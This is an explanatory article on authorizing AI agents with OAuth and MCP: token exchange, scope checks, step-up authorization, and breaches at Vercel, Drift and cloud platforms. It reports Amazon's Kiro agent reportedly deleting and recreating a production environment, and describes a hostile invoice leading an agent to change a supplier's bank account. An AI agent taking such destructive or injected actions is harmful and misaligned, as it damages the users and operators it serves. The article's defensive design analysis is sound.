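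The server validates both tokens. The bookkeeper's token may include a `may_act` claim (a claim is one statement inside a token) that names who is allowed to act for her. If the assistant is named there and the server's policy permits the exchange, the server issues a new token. Without the actor token, the server could issue only an impersonation token. The two results would look like this:

| Claim | What it records | Delegation | Impersonation |
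|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | User | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper |
| `act` | Agent | The invoice assistant | Absent |
| `aud` | Audience | The ledger | The ledger |
| `scope` | Permissions | `bills.add` | `bills.add` |
| `exp` | Expiry | 10:05, five minutes after issue | 10:05, five minutes after issue |

The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the authorization server's policy has to ensure this. The standard also lets the server skip authenticating the application that requests the exchange, but then anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

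The exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the tokens either. If the bookkeeper revoked her original token at 10:01, the new one might keep working until 10:05.

### When one agent hands work to another

If the assistant passes the bills to a sub-agent, a further exchange can record both agents by placing one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
  "aud": "ledger",
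  "scope": "bills.add",
  "exp": 1796378700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "bill-entry-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, the bill-entry agent. The inner one names the assistant, which acted before it. (The expiry is in seconds since the start of 1970.)

Under Jones and colleagues' rules, the ledger must base its decision only on the main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information. The bill-entry agent therefore gains no rights from a more privileged agent that came before it, but the ledger also can't refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent came earlier. To keep work from its mail-reading agent from reaching the ledger, the company would need its authorization server to refuse the exchange while the mail reader was still the current actor.

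Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks a way to manage longer chains. The `act` claim records who took part but not what limits applied at each step. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, also note that the authorization server writes the chain alone, without proof that the agent agreed to hand over the work. They propose a second claim with a signed record of each handover. The scope in each record must be no broader than in the previous one, and the agent handing over the work can add its own signature.

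Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange also lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors across successive exchanges. Similarly, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent an agent across different types of token. One company's server may therefore be unable to interpret a chain that another company's server recorded correctly.

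### What the assistant may actually do

A scope in a token is only one limit on the assistant. Its effective authority, *E*, is the intersection of four sets of permitted operations:

*E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*

An operation has to be in all four of these sets: what the user may do herself (*U*), what the granted scopes cover (*G*), what the platform ever allows this agent to do (*A*), and what the current execution context allows (*C*).

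Suppose the bookkeeper may add bills of up to $5,000, but only for the head office. She has granted a scope that covers adding and deleting bills, but not the separate scope for files. The platform limits the assistant to bills of $1,000 each. This execution may add bills totaling up to $6,000, along with their attachments.

| Operation | User's rights | Granted scopes | Agent's limits | This execution | Result |
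|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a $480 bill for the head office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Add a $480 bill for another branch | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Attach the invoice file to a bill | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Add a $1,200 bill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Delete a bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Each refusal comes from a different limit, so dropping any of the four would allow a request that should be refused. Whether a bill is allowed can also change during a run. Once the assistant has entered $5,700 of bills, only $300 remains, so the control plane should refuse a $480 bill that it would have allowed earlier.

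In practice, the four sets may be split between components. The accounting provider has the bookkeeper's rights and the granted scopes, while the control plane has the limits on the agent and the execution. Each can check a request against its own two sets, and a request that passes both checks is in the intersection of all four.

This works only if the provider checks the bookkeeper's own rights as well as the token's scopes. If the company connected the assistant through an administrator's account, *U* would be the administrator's rights, and the assistant could enter the other branch's bill. The control plane would then have to apply the bookkeeper's limits itself.

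### Why each service needs its own grant

The token exchange above was simple because one authorization server had records of everyone involved. The bookkeeper's real task uses outside mail and accounting providers, each with its own authorization server. The accounting provider has no reason to accept a token from the mail provider, and may not know that the two accounts belong to the same person. So the bookkeeper must complete the authorization-code flow twice, and the platform must store two sets of tokens.

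South considers OAuth adequate within one trust domain, such as a company's internal systems, but warns that it may be inadequate when an agent works across several. Placing an MCP server between the agent and a service doesn't remove the problem, because after the agent authenticates to the server, the server still has to authenticate to the service, often through custom code.

Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body for the internet, would reduce the number of separate connections. The first is identity chaining, which Liu and colleagues describe as combining token exchange with a signed authorization grant. At the platform's request, the company's authorization server would issue a signed statement about the bookkeeper, addressed to the accounting provider's server. That server would check the statement and issue its own access token. This requires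 the provider to trust the company's server. The proposal also doesn't specify how to represent the claims passed between the servers, so information about the agent could be lost.

The second proposal, the identity-assertion grant (also called Cross-App Access), uses trust that many companies already have. If the bookkeeper signs in to the accounting service through her company's identity provider, the service already relies on that provider to confirm who she is. The IETF (2026) describes how an application could use the proof of her sign-in to get an access token through the same identity provider.

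The main change would be that a company could approve connections through a policy at its identity provider, so the bookkeeper wouldn't have to approve every service separately. South expects this central control to reduce consent fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them. But the accounting provider would still issue the token for its own service. A self-employed bookkeeper with no company identity provider would probably have to keep connecting each account by hand.

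### The state of the IETF's work on agents

PKCE, resource indicators and token exchange are published standards. In mid-June 2026, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed identity chaining as approved but needing a revision before publication. The identity-assertion grant and OAuth 2.1 were still working-group drafts, which the group had adopted but not finished.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most established draft specifically about agents. It explains how to combine existing protocols and introduces no new ones. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on workload identity, which covers how running programs identify themselves, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption is an early step and doesn't make the draft a standard.

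Anyone can submit an individual draft, and many people have. According to the minutes of an OAuth meeting on 1 June (IETF, 2026), a participant had used Claude to find 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. Seven covered the mechanics of delegation, and the group was trying to work out where they overlapped. The proposals by Liu, Prasad and McGuinness are all individual drafts, as are several proposals for permissions tied to a task, so platforms that build on any of them now may have to change their systems later.

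### Is OAuth wrong for agents?

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) accept OAuth as a way to identify agents but call it "the wrong primitive" for authorizing their actions. They are criticizing an earlier version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft. They argue that OAuth assumes the token represents the client's intent, when the intent that should count is that of the agent's operator, the organization that deploys it. If the agent is the client, it both holds the credential that authorizes its actions and decides when to use it.

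One proposed design puts a separate process, called a kernel, on the only path between the agent and anything with real consequences. The kernel approves or refuses the agent's actions.

In OAuth, the token represents the user's approval, and the client is the party she has allowed to act on it. For example, a customer can let a printing service fetch her photos without the service's intentions being treated as hers. A delegation token makes this distinction explicit by naming the user and the agent separately.

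OAuth relies on the client to use the token as the user intended, which is risky when the client is an agent that may follow instructions an attacker has put in an invoice.

In the July version of the draft, Kasselman and colleagues define the agent as the program that calls the model, and they forbid the model from accessing credentials. A prompt injection then can't make the model reveal a token, but it can still lead the program to misuse one.

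Making the platform the OAuth client, as in the flow above, answers the objection better. The assistant can then only submit requests, and the control plane decides whether the broker attaches a token. Microsoft's single-use handles and SUDP's signed approvals also take that decision away from the agent. The objection applies more directly to products such as Auth0's Token Vault, which gives the agent a usable access token.

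When the platform is the client and the assistant has no other route to the service, the design comes close to what Dobrin and Chmiel want. Their tests support putting the decision outside the agent. In one, an adversarial program tried 704 times to change the protected core of a self-modifying AI system, and the kernel blocked every attempt. They assumed that the attacker couldn't read the operator's signing key, and the test didn't involve permissions at an outside service.

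A kernel can't replace OAuth in the bookkeeper's case. The operator doesn't control the accounting provider, which will reject a request without a valid credential even if the kernel has approved it. OAuth also lets the bookkeeper withdraw her grant at the accounting provider without the operator's help, which matters if she no longer trusts the operator.

Individual agents are harder to identify when the platform is the client. If the accounting provider sees the same `client_id` for every agent on the platform, it may have to block all of them to stop one. Delegation tokens would let it block only the invoice assistant, but both the authorization server and the accounting service would have to support the `act` claim.

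## What happens when an agent's permissions are too broad?

Permissions can become too broad in three ways. A user can grant an application more than it needs, and thieves have exploited such grants to steal data through two AI products. A platform can give new agents generous permissions by default, as researchers found on two large cloud platforms. An agent can also run with all the rights of the person who started it. An engineer's excess rights contributed to an outage at Amazon, the only one of these cases in which an agent's own decision played a part.

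### An "Allow All" grant at Vercel

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted the product "Allow All" permissions.

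By default, Google Workspace, Google's mail and office software for companies, lets employees give any outside application access to their Google data, according to Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*. Administrators can instead limit unapproved applications to basic sign-in information, such as a name and email address, or block them completely, and either setting would have stopped the grant. Context.ai says Vercel's configuration appears to have allowed the grant, and Vercel doesn't discuss its Workspace settings in its bulletin.

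A narrower grant would also have helped, but it's hard to say how much because neither company has published the exact scopes. The Hacker News (2026) reports a slightly different account from OX Security, which traces the breach to Context.ai's browser extension. The extension had permission to read a user's Google Drive files. Even read-only access can be dangerous if someone has saved a password in a document.

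The attacker's next step was at Context.ai, where Vercel's settings had no effect. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment who had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. The security firm Hudson Rock found that malware had stolen a Context.ai employee's passwords in February, which may explain how the intruder got in.

Context.ai hired a forensic firm, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. But shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. Context.ai learned of the stolen tokens only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied. If it had revoked every stored token in March, the copies would soon have stopped working, though the attacker may already have used the Vercel employee's token by then.

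According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and then got into the employee's Vercel account. Neither company has explained how the attacker got from one account to the other. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests several possibilities, including shared sign-on and credentials found in mail or files. A second check at Vercel's own login might have helped if the attacker used shared sign-on, and a grant that excluded mail might have been enough if the attacker found a password in the employee's mail.

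From the employee's account, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which often contain API keys and database passwords. Vercel encrypts all these variables, but according to *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, it can decrypt those marked "sensitive" only during builds. The attacker decrypted variables that weren't marked sensitive, and Vercel found no evidence that anyone had read those that were. Marking a key as sensitive would have protected it. Giving the employee's account no route to customers' secrets would also have protected them, but Vercel hasn't explained why the account had one.

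At the time, new variables were non-sensitive by default. On 20 April Vercel announced that it was making "sensitive" the default. It has since replaced that setting with two types of variable, Config and Secret, and team members can't read a Secret's value after it is saved.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a few more compromised accounts, but gave no total. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies confirmed that the attacker had not altered Vercel's published software packages. Someone using the name of the ShinyHunters hacking group offered the stolen data for $2 million, though a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor.

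Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not make them safe, because other services would still accept the stolen keys. Some keys may have leaked well before the warning. One customer reported that OpenAI had flagged a key as leaked on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, and said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach then.

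### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025 thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to export large amounts of data from those companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat-intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

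Google's own account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from about 8 to 18 August. The thieves queried support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. Google believes they mainly wanted credentials, because they then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers may paste passwords into support cases, so permission to read cases can give thieves access to systems outside Salesforce.

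A token that covered only the records Drift needed would have exposed less. Drift's email integration had a narrower connection, which limited the damage when the thieves stole its tokens too. On 9 August they used those tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but they couldn't reach other mailboxes at the same companies because only the accounts set up to work with Drift were accessible.

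On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google later revoked the email tokens and disabled the integration with Workspace. The thieves still had the data, so Larsen and colleagues advised companies to search their own records for secrets and replace any they found.

The Drift and Vercel cases were ordinary token theft. A thief with a bearer token can send requests directly to the service, so the vendor's model can't prevent this attack, however well it resists prompt injection. Attackers could steal a calendar app's tokens in the same way.

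Agent products make attractive targets. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, points out that they hold access grants from many customers, often with broad scopes, and that the companies running them are usually young and lack mature security programs. A credential broker that stores many users' tokens is also a target.

### Default roles on Google Cloud and AWS

An agent on a cloud platform runs under an identity whose permissions determine what the agent can access. The platform or a setup tool may create this identity automatically, and a developer who accepts the default may never check its permissions. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the defaults on two platforms and published its findings in 2026.

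Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for running customers' agents. By default, the agent ran under a Google-managed account that could read everything in the storage buckets of the customer's project. An agent built to answer questions about one spreadsheet could therefore have read payroll files stored in the same project. The account could also download restricted software images belonging to Google.

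The agents' default OAuth scopes were even broader. They covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. The scopes alone didn't give an agent access to these services, because it also needed a separate permission in Google's access-control system, which it lacked by default. The risk was that if an administrator later granted that permission, the scopes wouldn't limit it.

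In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts its agents use. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google confirmed that other controls prevented the default account from altering the production images, so a compromised agent could not have used it to tamper with other customers' agents.

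Google now offers a narrower alternative. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes an identity that belongs to a single agent. By default, it gives the agent access to models and to its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to the environment where the agent runs, so stolen tokens don't work elsewhere, a protection Drift's tokens lacked. Developers have to choose this identity when they create the agent.

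Unit 42's other subject was the starter toolkit for AgentCore, which lets developers deploy an agent on Amazon's cloud with a few commands. If the developer didn't specify a role, the toolkit created one with permissions across the whole AWS account. Unit 42 found that this role allowed an agent to:

- read and alter the memories of every other agent in the account
- download any container image, including other agents' code
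- start any other agent
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which are sandboxes for code the model writes

The last two could give an agent more power than its role allowed. A code interpreter runs with its own permissions, so an agent could use one to do something it was not permitted to do itself. This would make the interpreter a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system." *Runtime Permissions*, AWS's guide to the toolkit, now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects.

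AWS's current *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* page includes an example role for a running agent. The role has no access to other agents' memories or code interpreters, but it lets the agent download any container image in the same account and region. It also lets the agent obtain an access token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, without proof that the user has signed in. Elsewhere on the page, AWS advises customers to deny this permission in production if their application has signed tokens for its users. A developer who copied the example without reading that advice would leave the permission in place.

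Broad default permissions make a first deployment easier, since the developer doesn't have to work out why a new agent can't open a file. They cause no harm until an attacker takes control of the agent or the agent makes a mistake. Unit 42 demonstrated the problems in its own test deployments and reported no attacks on customers. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products that find excessive permissions.

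Still, a narrow default also protects developers who don't read a warning or don't act on it. Vercel's change to its environment variables was therefore a stronger response than a new paragraph in the documentation. Browser Use's role on AgentCore shows that a narrow role can be practical.

### Kiro and an engineer's access

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system the previous December. According to GeekWire's account of the report, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

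Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

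Amazon's account and the Financial Times's are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the Financial Times had already included Amazon's explanation about user error. They mainly disagree about whether to call Kiro's choice or the user error the cause.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through a manual action. The misconfigured role would have let a person delete the environment too. But a conventional script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that step into it, whereas an agent may use any unnecessary permission in its solution. This incident, like those involving the Azure SRE Agent, did not require an attacker.

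The Financial Times's sources described a second incident, which The Decoder reported involved another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages in Amazon's retail business. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were due to discuss it. Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Amazon hasn't published its internal reviews, so outsiders can't settle either dispute.

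After the Kiro outage, Amazon began requiring a second person to review production access. This makes it less likely that an engineer will have excessive rights without anyone noticing. But an agent that runs as the engineer still inherits whatever rights the reviewer approves, and many engineers legitimately need to delete things. Giving Kiro a separate role without permission to delete production environments would have blocked the deletion, even though the engineer's own role allowed it.

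## Who checks an agent's permissions, and when?

A narrow role protects an account only if something checks the agent's requests against that role. For the bookkeeper's assistant, this check can happen at four points, each with information unavailable at the others.

| Check | When it happens | What it can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's consent | When she connects a service or approves more scopes | What she wants, and whether she trusts the platform | The actions the agent will choose later |
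| The authorization server | When it issues or renews a token | Whether her grant still stands, and policy on the application | Individual bills |
| The control plane's gateway | Before each request leaves the platform | The task, earlier actions in the run and the remaining budget | Requests that take another route |
| The service | When each request arrives | Its current records and her current rights to them | The task she set |

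Consent is the only check based directly on what the bookkeeper wants, but it happens early. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that OAuth captures consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. The authorization server checks permissions against newer information, but only when it issues a token.

The gateway and the accounting provider, which make the last two checks, can examine each bill. The gateway can refuse a bill that would exceed the run's spending limit. The accounting provider can refuse a bill because a colleague already entered it this morning, but the gateway would have to look up that earlier entry.

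A product may check permissions at different points for different credentials, as GitHub's MCP server does (GitHub, 2026). With an older type of personal token, the server looks up the token's scopes when it starts and hides the tools they don't cover. With a newer type, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to reject calls the token doesn't allow. With OAuth, it requests a missing scope when the agent first needs it. Hiding tools prevents some failed calls, but the API still has to enforce the limits in case a request arrives some other way.

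### The scope check, step by step

When a request reaches the accounting provider, the check can run as follows:

1. Verify that a trusted authorization server issued the token, that it hasn't expired, and that this service is its audience. If not, reject the token.
2. Work out which scopes the operation needs, given its arguments.
3. Compare them with the token's scopes, counting a broad scope as including any narrower ones it implies.
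4. If a scope is missing, ask for it. If the scopes are sufficient, allow the operation, unless the user herself has no right to do it or another rule forbids it.

Suppose the provider has a tool called `add_bill`, which can also attach a file. The assistant's token covers bills but not files.

| Step | Add the $480 bill | Add the bill with the invoice attached |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, expiry, audience | Valid | Valid |
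| Scopes needed | `bills:write` | `bills:write` and `files:write` |
| Scopes in the token | `bills:write` | `bills:write` |
| Result | Allowed, since the bookkeeper may add bills for the head office | Refused, with a request for the missing permission |

Both calls use the same tool, and only the attachment changes the result. A rule based on the tool's name alone would have to block the first call or allow the second.

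The second step is easy to get wrong. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, proposed adding the check to MCP's official TypeScript toolkit. In the first version, a tool that listed two required scopes would accept a token with either one. A reviewer noticed this, and the revised version requires all listed scopes unless the developer specifies acceptable alternatives. It can still wrongly allow a request if a tool needs two scopes and one has a broader substitute, because the substitute alone satisfies the check.

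The proposed code also has to finish the check before the tool starts, because by then the server has committed to an HTTP status code. If a tool turns out to need another scope while it is running, the code can't request that scope.

Some operations have several acceptable combinations of scopes. Soormally's *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* describes how the software company WunderGraph handles them in its Cosmo router. The router serves GraphQL, a query language in which each request specifies the data fields to return. Developers mark each field with the scopes it requires, and the router works out each tool's requirements from the fields the tool uses.

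In Soormally's example, a tool reads two fields. The first needs `read:fact` or `read:all`. The second needs both `read:employee` and `read:private`, or just `read:all`. This gives four combinations:

- `read:fact`, `read:employee` and `read:private`
- `read:fact` and `read:all`
- `read:all`, `read:employee` and `read:private`
- `read:all`

If the token has none of these combinations, the router requests the one with the fewest missing scopes, and WunderGraph breaks ties by taking the first. A token with `read:employee` and `read:private` is one scope short of three combinations, so the router picks the first and the client needs only `read:fact`. But a token with none of the scopes is one short of `read:all` and at least two short of every other combination. The same rule would request `read:all`, the broadest permission, because it counts missing scopes without considering how much access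 each one gives.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone, without further authorization checks on the server, as a common mistake. For example, adding a bill for another branch requires only the `bills:write` scope, but the bookkeeper isn't allowed to add one. The provider should refuse that request outright, because a token with more scopes wouldn't change her rights.

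### MCP's rules since July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how a platform and a tool server exchange the results of these checks. Authorization is optional in MCP, but where a server supports it over the web, the protocol's authorization specification treats the MCP server as the service in OAuth and the MCP client as the application. In the bookkeeper's case, the control plane is the client, and the accounting provider runs the server.

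The control plane may first send a request with no token. The server answers with status 401, meaning that it needs a valid token. The response can point to a document that names the authorization servers the server trusts. The response should also list the scopes needed for the request, so that the control plane can ask for only those.

If there is no hint, the client requests every scope in the document's `scopes_supported` list, so the list determines how broad the first token is. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain the minimum for basic use, and the best-practice guide warns against publishing every scope there. WunderGraph's router publishes them all, and Soormally calls clients that request them all in advance "well-behaved". Requesting every scope in advance spares users later prompts, but it brings back the broad tokens that WunderGraph introduced per-tool scopes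 to avoid.

Every later request must carry the token, and the server must validate it, including its audience. An invalid or expired token gets another 401. If the token is valid but lacks a scope, the server should answer with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`. For the bill with an attachment, the core of the answer would be:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
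                         scope="bills:write files:write"
```

The server should list all the scopes for the operation at once, so the bookkeeper doesn't get separate prompts for the bill and the file. The control plane can then request a wider token and retry, which is known in MCP as step-up authorization. Under the specification, clients should retry only a few times.

The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a client acting for a user attempt step-up, so a control plane can first compare the requested scope with the execution context. The bookkeeper's task includes attachments, so asking her for `files:write` makes sense. If a hostile invoice led the assistant to try to change a supplier's bank account, the control plane could refuse to seek `suppliers:write` without prompting her.

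The July revision also adds a check by the client. A platform uses many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one could try to get the platform to send it a code issued by an honest server. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the platform would send its secret string along with the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded before the login. This works only if the honest server identifies itself in the response, which the specification recommends but doesn't yet require.

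Many MCP servers have no scopes to check. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published before the revision, found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

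Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. These servers let new clients register automatically, and outsiders could test them. The researchers had to exclude 316 others because of strict corporate access controls, so the result may not apply to better-defended servers.

### Why a server may not pass tokens on

An MCP server often sits between the agent and the service that holds the data. Suppose a small software firm runs an MCP server whose tools call the accounting provider's API. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the control plane's token to the provider, a practice it calls token passthrough, although that would be the simplest design. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the server to accept only tokens issued for it and to use a separate token for the provider.

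If the firm's server and the provider accepted the same token, anyone who compromised the server could collect tokens and use them directly at the provider. If the server forwards tokens, the provider's logs may also attribute a request to the wrong party, and the server may be unable to tell its clients apart.

Using separate tokens means two scope checks. The control plane's token might cover only `bills:write`, while the firm's token covers bills, files and suppliers because the server needs it for all its tools. The provider sees only the second token. If the firm's server doesn't check the first, it becomes a confused deputy and lets the assistant do anything the second token allows.

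The extra step also complicates consent. Once the bookkeeper has approved the firm's server, the provider may skip the consent screen the next time, even when a different application is making the request. If a server uses one fixed identity with the provider, MCP therefore requires it to get her consent separately for each application that registers with the server. The problem may be widespread, because 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested connected onward to other services in this way.

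### WunderGraph's endless login

Asking for scopes one operation at a time works only if somebody keeps track of the earlier scopes. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes WunderGraph's test of its server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript toolkit.

The client connected with `employees:read` and read some employee records. When it tried to update a record, the server required `employees:write`. The client requested only that scope, so its new token no longer included `employees:read`. The next read failed, so the client requested only `employees:read` and got a token that couldn't write. The cycle kept repeating, and the browser opened for another login each time.

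The toolkit's code replaced the list of scopes when it should have added to it. The specification at the time was partly responsible, because it advised servers to include the scopes a client already had whenever they requested additional ones. The toolkit relied on this, but WunderGraph's server followed RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for bearer tokens, under which a server lists the scopes needed for the requested resource.

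Soormally argues that RFC 6750 divides the work more sensibly. The server has the requirements for each operation, and the client has a record of the scopes it requested. If the server had to repeat previously requested scopes, it would need to inspect each client's token, and its response would no longer describe what the operation requires.

WunderGraph reported the problem to the maintainers of both the toolkit and the specification and proposed three clarifications, all of which are in the revised specification: the server lists the scopes the current operation needs, the client adds them to its earlier scopes, and the server's list is authoritative only for the current operation. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) lists preserving earlier scopes as one of the revision's six refinements to authorization.

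Older clients may still replace their scopes, so WunderGraph added a setting that makes its server repeat the ones already in the token. In May, SamMorrowDrums wrote that GitHub's server would keep doing the same at least until the code editor VS Code combined scopes itself. Other clients may not offer step-up at all. An undated bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who saw the scope error but could not approve the missing scope within the session.

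### How a token's permissions grow

Under the revised rule, the client next requests *R* ∪ *C*, where *R* is the set of scopes it has requested so far and *C* is the set in the server's latest answer. This fixes the loop, but the set of requested scopes never shrinks.

Suppose the bookkeeper's connection starts with read access, and she approves each request for more:

| The assistant tries to | Server asks for | Token's scopes afterwards |
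|---|---|---|
| List this month's bills | `bills:read` | `bills:read` |
| Add the $480 bill | `bills:write` | `bills:read`, `bills:write` |
| Attach the invoice | `bills:write`, `files:write` | `bills:read`, `bills:write`, `files:write` |
| Correct a supplier's phone number | `suppliers:write` | All of these and `suppliers:write` |
| Change a supplier's bank account, as a hostile invoice instructs | Nothing | No change |

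The last attempt passes the scope check without a prompt. The bookkeeper approved changes to suppliers so the assistant could update a phone number, but the same scope also covers bank accounts. Her token now allows as much as if she had granted everything at the start. Step-up authorization did limit what the assistant could do earlier in the run, and anyone who stole the first token could only have read bills.

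The permissions can also become narrower again, for example if the bookkeeper declines a scope and the authorization server issues fewer than the client requested. The specification is inconsistent about which scopes the client should then keep. In one place it recommends keeping those previously *granted*, but its step-up procedure uses those previously *requested*. If the bookkeeper declined `files:write`, a client that followed the procedure literally would ask for it again at the next step-up.

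A complete new login could also reset the list. SamMorrowDrums found that the specification does not define whether a client should then drop the scopes it has accumulated, and warned that different toolkits would come to handle this differently. A proposal for the Python toolkit would have the client drop them, on the grounds that a new login is a natural time to return to fewer permissions. OAuth also lets a client request a narrower access token when it uses a refresh token, but the underlying grant stays as broad as before.

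The platform doesn't have to wait for any of these. It can use token exchange to get a narrower token for each execution, if the authorization server supports it. The control plane can also enforce its own limits, regardless of what the token allows. If the execution context didn't include changes to suppliers, the gateway would refuse changes to both the phone number and the bank account.

### Is the user still there?

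An agent can get a wider token without a person having just approved it. The authorization server may grant the extra scope under a company policy, and Soormally promotes WunderGraph's design as letting agents step up "without a human in the loop". An agent acting for itself may have no user to ask.

Conversely, an agent may already have the scope it needs when nobody has looked at the session for hours. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of a user who grants administrator access when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes a production database. The token is valid and its scopes are sufficient, so the request goes through. Renewing the token wouldn't have prevented this, because renewal doesn't require the user to sign in again.

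RFC 9470, a separate OAuth standard, lets a service refuse a request because the user's login is too old or too weak, and specify how recent the next login must be. MCP hasn't adopted it. If an MCP server instead tried to make the user log in again by demanding another scope, the agent could gain more permission when no one was watching.

WorkOS recommends a separate approval tied to the user, the exact operation and a fresh login. The passkey signature in SUDP would meet these conditions. WorkOS sells login software, so it benefits from this advice, but the gap in MCP does exist.

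An MCP server can get such an approval by pausing a tool call and sending the user to a web page. The server must then verify that the person who opens the page is the user who started the call, because someone could otherwise forward the link and get another person's approval.

Some services check for the user's presence themselves. GitHub's *sudo mode* asks people to authenticate again before sensitive actions, such as viewing recovery codes. They can then take further sensitive actions for two hours, and each one restarts the two-hour period. An agent acting through the user's browser session could therefore extend this period with its own actions. For high-impact actions, companies can now also require a new login or a multi-factor challenge, which GitHub calls proof of presence.

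### Routes around the check

A check can stop only the requests that reach it. In Microsoft's enforcement gap, an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel. The same could happen in a ledger if the gateway refused `delete_bill` but allowed an import tool to overwrite existing bills with an empty file. Microsoft now asks in its design reviews whether another tool or route could produce the same effect as a blocked action.

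It helps to attach permission rules to the data rather than to the tool. One of WunderGraph's tools accepts any GraphQL query, so the router can't calculate the tool's required scopes in advance and instead calculates them from the fields each query touches. A protected field then requires the same scopes whether the agent reads it through a narrow tool or a query it wrote itself. The router can do this because it can inspect every field in a query. This is harder for a gateway handling an imported spreadsheet or a shell script, whose effects may not be clear until it runs.

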